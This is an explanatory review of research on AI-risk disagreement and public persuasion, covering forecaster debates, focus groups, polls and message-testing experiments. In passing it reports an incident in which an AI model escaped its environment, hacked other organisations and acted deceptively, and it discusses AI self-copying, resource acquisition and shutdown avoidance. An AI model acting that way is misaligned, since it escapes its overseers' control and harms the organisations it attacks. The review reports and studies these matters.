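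Critics of the tournament suspected that participants hadn't engaged enough with the arguments, or that nobody had presented the case for AI risk well. The institute designed a second study in April and May 2023 to answer them. For this study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

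The two groups argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in private video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. Moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

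Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap in percentage points by a fifth, but the concerned group's odds were still 208 times the sceptics', down from 333 times.

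Even this small convergence came only partly from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the fact that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them cut an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of this shift in public opinion. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error and four lowered them, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Without a control group that followed the news but took no part in the debate, it is hard to say how much the arguments contributed.

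The choice of participants also made large changes less likely. The researchers recruited the sceptics from the 2022 tournament and required an estimate below 1%, so most had already heard months of argument without being persuaded, and people who change their minds easily were less likely to be selected. The study therefore shows how persistent strong disagreement can be, but not how a typical expert would respond to 80 hours of reading and debate.

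### What the two groups disagreed about

The sceptics were not doubtful about AI progress in general. At the end of the project, the researchers compared the groups on a wider set of questions. These are median answers:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
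| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| AI does any of these within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of serious harm over a thousand years were close. They mostly disagreed about what happens between the arrival of such AI and any disaster. Sceptics expected this period to last centuries because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies would be slow to adopt new systems. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development and thought it could act in the physical world through people and computer networks, without robots.

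They also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. Concerned participants thought many different goals would give it a reason to remove humans, who might compete with it for resources or try to stop it. Sceptics accepted that an AI could have such goals but saw no reason to expect them. One thought an AI might just as easily spend all its time on pure mathematics. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes without trying to kill every cockroach on Earth.

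The two groups also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needs explaining. Sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events. If it takes six steps and each has a one-in-three chance, the probability is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. Many in the concerned group thought survival would require such a chain. If humanity must get three things right and has a 90% chance with each, it survives with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Two people can therefore agree that long chains of events are unlikely and still give estimates that differ by a factor of about 200.

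*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after analyzing arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The guests disagreed mainly about causes, forecasts and the nature of intelligence and control, and much less about moral values. However, the reasons they gave in public may not be the reasons they came to hold their views.

### Why so much argument moved so little

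Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers largely matched the arguments that side gave for itself. Concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is very hard, and sceptics could explain why alignment is a difficult technical problem. A few people did complain that the other group had misunderstood them, and listing an argument is a fairly easy test of understanding it. But if misunderstanding had caused most of the disagreement, the two groups should have moved closer together over the eight weeks than they did.

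The researchers also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. The one expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In their example, a sceptic given the alias Blake starts with an estimate of 0.20%, and a concerned participant, Yael, starts with 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly change. Weighted by how likely the two thought each result was, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, because Yael would be reassured if testers didn't find these abilities.

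This is partly arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. People with such low estimates must therefore expect most evidence to barely move them, but they could still react strongly to a real surprise. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if testers had found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that.

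The discussion produced no such surprise. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. The concerned group could explain why an AI might seek power, but in the spring of 2023 it couldn't point to a convincing example of one doing so. More hours of the same arguments were unlikely to persuade the sceptics, because they objected to this type of argument.

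The groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would have learned more if superforecasters had changed their minds. Both responses seem reasonable, since people expect those whose judgment they trust to respond to good evidence. But it means that neither group could persuade the other just by being sincere and well informed.

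Past accuracy gave superforecasters and specialists little reason to defer to each other. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both underestimated AI progress. Nobody can check their estimates for 2100 yet.

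Experts in other fields also resist changing their minds, though perhaps less so. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on a joint study with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars usually had new data from their joint research to respond to, while participants in the AI project had each other's arguments and the news.

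### Three explanations for why the informed move less

A talk may move newcomers more than experts because the experts already changed their minds when they first heard the arguments, years earlier. The 2016 data fit this explanation, since readers who knew more about AI risk were more concerned before they read anything. The Harvard data don't fit it. If newcomers had been catching up, they should have started with lower estimates than the experts and ended near them. But familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk, and afterwards less familiar people tended to have higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

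The people who came to the Harvard talk may have been too unusual for the result to settle this. Perhaps newcomers attended only if they were already alarmed, while experts came for many reasons. A weaker version of the early-change explanation is that informed people have already taken the arguments into account, whatever they concluded. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% after weighing the case for AI risk and rejecting it has no reason to change that estimate when they hear the case again. This version fits the forecasters' behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why they rejected the case.

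Experts may have been harder to move because they already knew good objections. Grace and Young's poll gives this some support, because people's estimates tended to fall when counterarguments accompanied the argument. But at Harvard, near-newcomers became more concerned even though they heard Kestin's counterarguments. Either Soares answered them well enough, or newcomers gave them less weight than an expert would. The study can't show what effect the objections had, because everyone heard the same conversation.

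The adversarial collaboration provides better evidence that informed people start from different assumptions. Both sides could state the objections, but they still disagreed about whether theory is good evidence, how fast the world usually changes and whose opinion counts. They also drew different conclusions from the same imagined events. If the sceptics had only been missing a fact or an objection, the discussion should have supplied it. But the researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so differences in outlook may matter less among experts with more moderate views.

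Many of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey had barely heard of these ideas, so they can't have changed their minds about them long ago or known detailed objections to them. If they really are hard to move, the likelier cause is their general assumptions about technology and evidence, as the complaints about speculation also suggest. But they might move as readily as other newcomers if someone gave them more than five minutes of reading.

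An experiment could separate these explanations by using a short quiz to measure how familiar people are with the topic, then giving people at every level an argument that even the experts had not heard. If experts moved as much as newcomers, that would mean they usually move less because they have already heard the standard arguments. A random half of each group could also read the best objections to test the second explanation, since the objections should reduce the effect much more among newcomers than among experts who already know them. If experts still moved less than newcomers who had read the objections, the best remaining explanation would be that the two groups hold different assumptions. Nobody appears to have run such a study, and finding an argument new to experts might be the hardest part.

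## Expert warnings, deadlines and real incidents

People can become worried about AI without following an argument for why it is dangerous. They may trust the person warning them, believe the danger is close, or hear that an AI system has already done something alarming. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's 2019 argument that public fear of existential risk may come more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. However, focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggested that an incident could persuade people who had not been persuaded by prominent warnings.

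### Company heads and an escaped AI model

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Participants heard a script meant to start with current problems such as job losses, move on to catastrophe and end with proposals for regulation.

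In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

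In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider as they listen, up for parts they like or believe and down for parts they don't. Software averages the settings second by second, so researchers can see which sentences raised or lowered the average, and a moderator can then ask the group why. This is useful for editing a script, but the dial records people's immediate reactions to each sentence, and a person can find a story gripping without changing their view of how likely a catastrophe is.

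Engagious calls the incident's persuasive effect "sizable" but doesn't report dial scores or the number of participants. Suppose each round included 20 conservatives in groups of ten, and their dial settings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale. A difference between rounds in their average setting would then have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

Even a much larger difference wouldn't show that the incident caused it. Engagious replaced the company heads with the incident, so conservatives may have responded better partly because nobody was asking them to trust Musk, Altman and Amodei. Engagious also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have won over people who were thinking the same thing. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed in the first round, with the argument that AI is dehumanising.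 The rounds were also two or three weeks apart, so other news may have affected the responses.

Researchers could find out what made the difference by randomly assigning people to hear the same script with the company heads' warnings, the incident, both or neither. Engagious did not do this, but its explanation is believable because the sceptical forecasters and the machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot also wanted evidence instead of theory.

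Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. But these promises are not a rebuttal to a story about an escaped model. An opponent who explained why the incident was less alarming than it sounded might have been more persuasive.

In the first round, participants had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stricter export controls on chips. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as a general idea but accepted specific measures, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

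### The same message from different people

To learn whether the messenger matters, researchers have to keep the message the same and randomly vary the name attached to it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on warnings of human extinction. The excerpts that Field gave to machine-learning experts differed in content as well as author. The text on expert opinion did worst in Grace and Young's poll, but the low probability quoted in it may explain the result.

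The closest experiment is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of five groups. Four groups read a short text that was either positive, about energy savings, or negative, about AI's heavy use of electricity, and that came from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating, compared with the group that read nothing:

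| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message had a large effect, but it made almost no difference who delivered it. The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points (p = 0.001), and this drop was significant for both messengers. The messenger significantly affected only one outcome, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges (p = 0.036). With so many outcomes, chance could easily produce one such result.

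But Brodeur and colleagues compared two fairly similar messengers. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. A company head who profits from AI and an employee who has just resigned in protest over it differ much more.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested a bigger contrast between stated authors. Participants read an AI-written message supporting a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

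In both experiments, the message gave readers information or reasons that they could judge for themselves, which many warnings about AI don't do. If a researcher says only that the chance of extinction is above 10%, the listener has little basis for judging the claim except who the researcher is. Engagious's first script relied on this kind of appeal. The messenger probably matters more for such a warning than for a text that makes a case. An experiment could test this by attributing the same short warning to a company head, a former employee or an independent scientist, with and without an explanation of the danger.

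### AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Some people are unconcerned because they think the danger is far away. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with a 2023 statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A common answer was that AI was not yet a threat, and many who gave it thought other threats were more imminent. This suggests that they would worry more if they expected the danger sooner.

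In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to predicted dates for job losses from AI, rather than for catastrophe. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and that AI capable of this would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

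People who read that the technology was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, concern about technological unemployment was modestly higher than in the control group, but participants hardly changed their views on when job losses would happen or what the government should do about them.

Of the forecasts taken separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. A near date makes a danger more urgent but can also be harder to believe, and readers who dismiss a forecast for 2026 won't be frightened by how close it is.

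However, the result doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. If the 2060 forecast had raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast by 0.10, only the first effect might be statistically significant, even though the two are almost the same size. With about 610 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups, so it could have missed a small effect of the date but probably not a large one.

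Dates might matter more in warnings about catastrophe than in warnings about unemployment. A nurse who accepts that AI will replace many workers can still expect to keep her own job, but she can't expect to survive human extinction. A date also tells people whether they or their children would be alive at the time, so a 60-year-old might worry about extinction in 2030 but not in 2100. But a forecast of extinction within two years may be even harder to believe than a forecast of mass unemployment. The dates people find plausible have probably also changed since March 2024, as AI has improved.

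### A researcher resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, so the public was hearing an insider's warning and a deadline at the same time.

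Politico's pollsters surveyed 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Later that week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

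About half of people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction really believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible because a person can believe that a company head is sincerely afraid and still not trust him to build AI safely. Warnings from company heads might therefore raise both concern and distrust.

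### How much the wording matters

The difference between the Politico poll's 63% and an older figure of 53% doesn't measure the effect of the warnings, because the two polls asked different questions. The older figure comes from an October 2025 survey and is the share who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. The two results therefore don't support the conclusion in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) that the events of September "did move the numbers".

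Other polls show how much such differences matter. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, and YouGov asked earlier in the year about technology in general:

| Pollster | When | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
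| YouGov | Early 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Late September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

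The share who believe in the danger halves between October and June in these polls, then nearly triples by the end of September. Much of this is more likely due to differences in wording than to changes in belief. Questions about concern can also mix how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be, as a commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out about an earlier YouGov poll.

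### The same question before and after

No earlier poll seems to have used Politico's wording, but two other pollsters each repeated one of their own questions. YouGov found that between 2023 and September 2026, liberals became much more concerned about AI ending humanity and conservatives did not. This matches Engagious's finding that company heads' warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. However, AI improved enormously and became a political issue over those roughly three years, and most of the rise in liberals' concern could have happened before Coxon resigned. Conservatives may also have been listening to President Trump, who dismissed the fears of extinction.

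The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. A week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% thought so in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after Coxon's warning, the figure was 53%. The whole increase therefore came months before the warning. Without the March poll, the resignation would have looked like an obvious cause of a rise from 44% to 53%. Because the question is about daily life, concern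 about extinction could still have risen in September without affecting the answers.

Concern about AI in general was already growing before the resignation. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported in August that Americans had become more worried over the years and that job losses were a major concern among young adults. An increase between two polls may simply continue a trend like this, or it may be noise. The Politico poll had a margin of error of 2.2 points, so if an equally large poll had asked the same question in August, a change of up to about 3 points could easily have been due to chance.

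If such an August poll existed and showed a jump of 10 points, the change would be too big for chance, but Coxon's warning would be only one of several possible causes. The incident that Engagious used in its focus groups had become public during the summer. On 12 September, the day before Politico's pollsters started, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. Coxon's posts probably helped make all of this bigger news, but two polls can't show how concerned people would have been without them.

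If a pollster had asked the same question every day, a jump on 9 September would be much clearer evidence of the resignation's effect than a rise between spring and autumn. Researchers could also show the posts to a random half of a sample and compare their answers with the other half's. But in the weeks after the resignation, many people in the control group would already have seen the posts.

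## Extinction or nearer harms: which message moves people to act

Someone can become more worried about AI and still do nothing about it, so campaigners also want to raise the issue's salience (how high it ranks among the problems a person thinks important) and get people to act. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that over 90% of Americans considered guardrails for AI at least somewhat important. But Wiblin pointed out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities want AI developed more carefully but don't yet regard this as extremely important. Wilson cites an older survey in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

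Politicians have more reason to act on an issue when voters rank it highly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction won't make AI a priority for voters, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They too want to reduce catastrophic AI risk, but disagree with other campaigners about tactics. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and one works for the campaign agency Blue State. The fourth works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank whose website presents the paper as joint work with the other two organisations. They are experienced in public campaigning, but they were also testing a strategy they favour.

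### Why extinction might be the wrong message

Trippenbach and colleagues begin their case with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people protect themselves by holding on more tightly to their existing view of the world. A person who hears "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may notice the message because it is bold, then dismiss it because it is frightening. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to act on such a message, and so overestimate how well it works on others.

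People also misjudge exponential growth. If an AI system's ability doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times as great after ten years. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first year would predict that it will be only 11 times as great. A scenario in which AI improves itself and overtakes humanity within a few years sounds absurd to that person.

The last argument is that people engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Most people have had a job and many have children, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues note that worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even during well-publicised events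 such as the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### Eighteen messages compared

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their idea on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

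This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Here is an invented example in which 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
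|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which is useful because participants who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk last.

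The scores only compare the messages with one another. In the example they add up to zero, and they would however persuasive the messages were, because every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. Suppose the jobs message would lead 33 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message 30, with the other two in between. If everyone ranked the messages in that order, extinction would come last every time and score −1, the lowest possible, although it was nearly as effective as the jobs message. The ranking would also look the same if none of the messages persuaded anybody.

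Trippenbach and colleagues asked participants to predict which message would make them act. People are probably no better at predicting this than at judging what has already changed their minds. The study did not measure how worried participants were before and after reading, or give them a petition to sign.

Another weakness is that the result for existential risk depends on only three messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so its score is fairly precise, but a single message can skew the average for its theme. One poorly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. The existential risk messages may have had a similar problem, and a different writer might have produced better ones.

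The abstract also overstates how consistent the ranking was. It describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results the theme ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### Do people avoid messages about death?

Terror management theory would predict the low score for existential risk, but people might also have rejected those messages because they found extinction unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the psychological effects they describe applies to AI.

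One well-known finding behind the theory has also failed to replicate. In the original experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or something unthreatening. Those who wrote about death then more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a project in which 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with about 1,550 participants, found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis. Even if the effect is real, it would not show that thoughts of death make people ignore a warning about AI.

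Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger, is more directly relevant. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no conditions under which they backfired. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Most of this research is about health, where people can often reduce the risk themselves, for example by quitting smoking. Because nobody can prevent human extinction alone, an extinction warning may need a believable course of action even more than a health warning does.

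Trippenbach and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the idea that people turn away from reminders of death. Participants in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk, although both can remind readers of their own death just as easily.

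### Do people misjudge how fast AI will improve?

There is good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, even highly educated people who know about the bias. This bias could well make warnings of fast self-improvement less believable. But it should weaken warnings about jobs too, because someone who expects AI to improve slowly should also expect it to replace few workers. Jobs still came first in the MaxDiff test.

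Correcting the mistake might not help much either. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts of imminent job losses were not significantly more alarming than forecasts of distant ones. Arguments for extinction risk also don't have to rely on exponential growth. The argument that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals is just as worrying if the dangerous system takes thirty years to arrive.

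### Do people only care about what affects them?

The psychological research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite here shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. It doesn't follow that they will act only on dangers that affect them personally.

In the MaxDiff test, people without children ranked the children theme second. Participants aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, although most were presumably retired with adult children. Trippenbach and colleagues think they were worried as grandparents. That is plausible, but it would mean the message moved them through concern for other people, and extinction would also kill their grandchildren.

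A study by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, also found more concern for others. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 43% of 403 Americans were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on their own lives.

A message may need to be concrete more than personal. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* compared several stories of harm from AI, and readers found the one about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent most compelling. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. A catastrophe that hasn't happened can apparently hold readers' attention if the story is about one person instead of billions.

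Trippenbach and colleagues make an exception for nuclear war, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* did affect public opinion. They attribute this to people's memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about nuclear war should work less well now that few people have such memories. In September 2025, however, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign eight different petitions. One was a British petition to "stop the risk of nuclear war", and results were fairly consistent across the eight.

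### The case for mentioning extinction plainly

MIRI has kept extinction at the centre of its public campaigns. In November 2026 it released an advertisement, made with the agency Don't Panic, for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive, who wanted people to "see what they're being signed up for" and refuse. On this view, people have a right to know about the danger even if another message would collect more signatures.

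The choice of message also affects what people ask for. MIRI is campaigning for a halt, but someone worried only about unemployment might be satisfied with retraining or a basic income, and a worried parent with age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also apply to catastrophic risks, but they warn that campaigns could stall at measures such as parental controls.

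*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur who also favours starting with nearer harms, gives examples of narrow causes leading to broad laws. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell, who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to chatbots. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another requiring leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both passed in the same session, but that doesn't show the first helped the second, and the entrepreneur calls this link unproven.

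MIRI's advertisement drew criticism even from people who share its aims. rcc objected that the advertisement never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so viewers learn only that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Commenter Caleb Biddulph replied that films have made the idea of AI killing humanity familiar and that many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later. Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought any advertising was better than none because silence suggests that few people care. Research on fear appeals partly supports rcc's criticism, since frightened viewers need to understand how stopping superintelligence would prevent the danger.

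Extinction arguments also put off some potential supporters. One reader of the entrepreneur's post was seriously concerned about smaller harms but would not join a movement focused only on extinction, because they thought the extinction arguments were wrong. But campaigners may be able to use both messages. The script that worked best in Engagious's focus groups began with present problems and ended with catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines do not reduce concern about present harms.

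### Other lists, other winners

A ranking depends on which messages the researchers include. In October 2025, the same month as the MaxDiff test, Clearer Thinking showed 403 participants 16 concerns about AI in random order. It randomly assigned about half of them to read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest to also read a longer description with examples. Everyone rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

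Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and jobs. The MaxDiff test had no separate theme for any of the first three, so jobs might not have won against them. Superintelligence ranked below the top four, but its average rating was above 2, or "somewhat concerned". The short definition described superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans at almost everything and did not mention extinction, so the study measured something milder than fear of extinction.

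People who gave higher ratings to one of the 16 concerns, such as deepfakes, tended to give higher ratings to others, such as superintelligence. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners who hope to start with one harm and move on to another, but it doesn't show that raising one concern would raise the others. Some people may be more anxious in general, or may give higher numbers on any scale.

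A trial in Britain came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 adults, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's earlier funding proposal, describes a plan to give different groups different harms to read about and then offer them real actions, such as signing a petition. The table compares the results with the two American studies:

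| Study | Measure | Highest | Jobs | Extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | Jobs | 1st of 6 themes | Existential risk: last |
| Clearer Thinking | Concern from 0 to 4 | Misinformation | 4th of 16 concerns | Superintelligence: outside the top four |
| Social Change Lab | Index of willingness to act | Environmental harms (100) | 58 | Extinction: 14, the lowest |

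Environmental harms came first in Britain but were missing from both American lists. The trial is better evidence against leading with extinction than the MaxDiff ranking, because it measured how willing people were to act after reading. But the post reports index scores, not how many people in each group acted. Environmental harms were not necessarily seven times as effective as extinction, because a small difference can look very large if researchers stretch their results to fill a scale from 0 to 100. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this figure doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

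The entrepreneur also compares real campaigns. About 300 people joined a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But attending a protest takes much more effort than signing a petition. A fairer comparison might be Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which has collected 29,455 signatures. That comparison is also inconclusive, because Care2 can reach people across the whole country and the Pennsylvania campaign was local.

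### News articles about everyday harms

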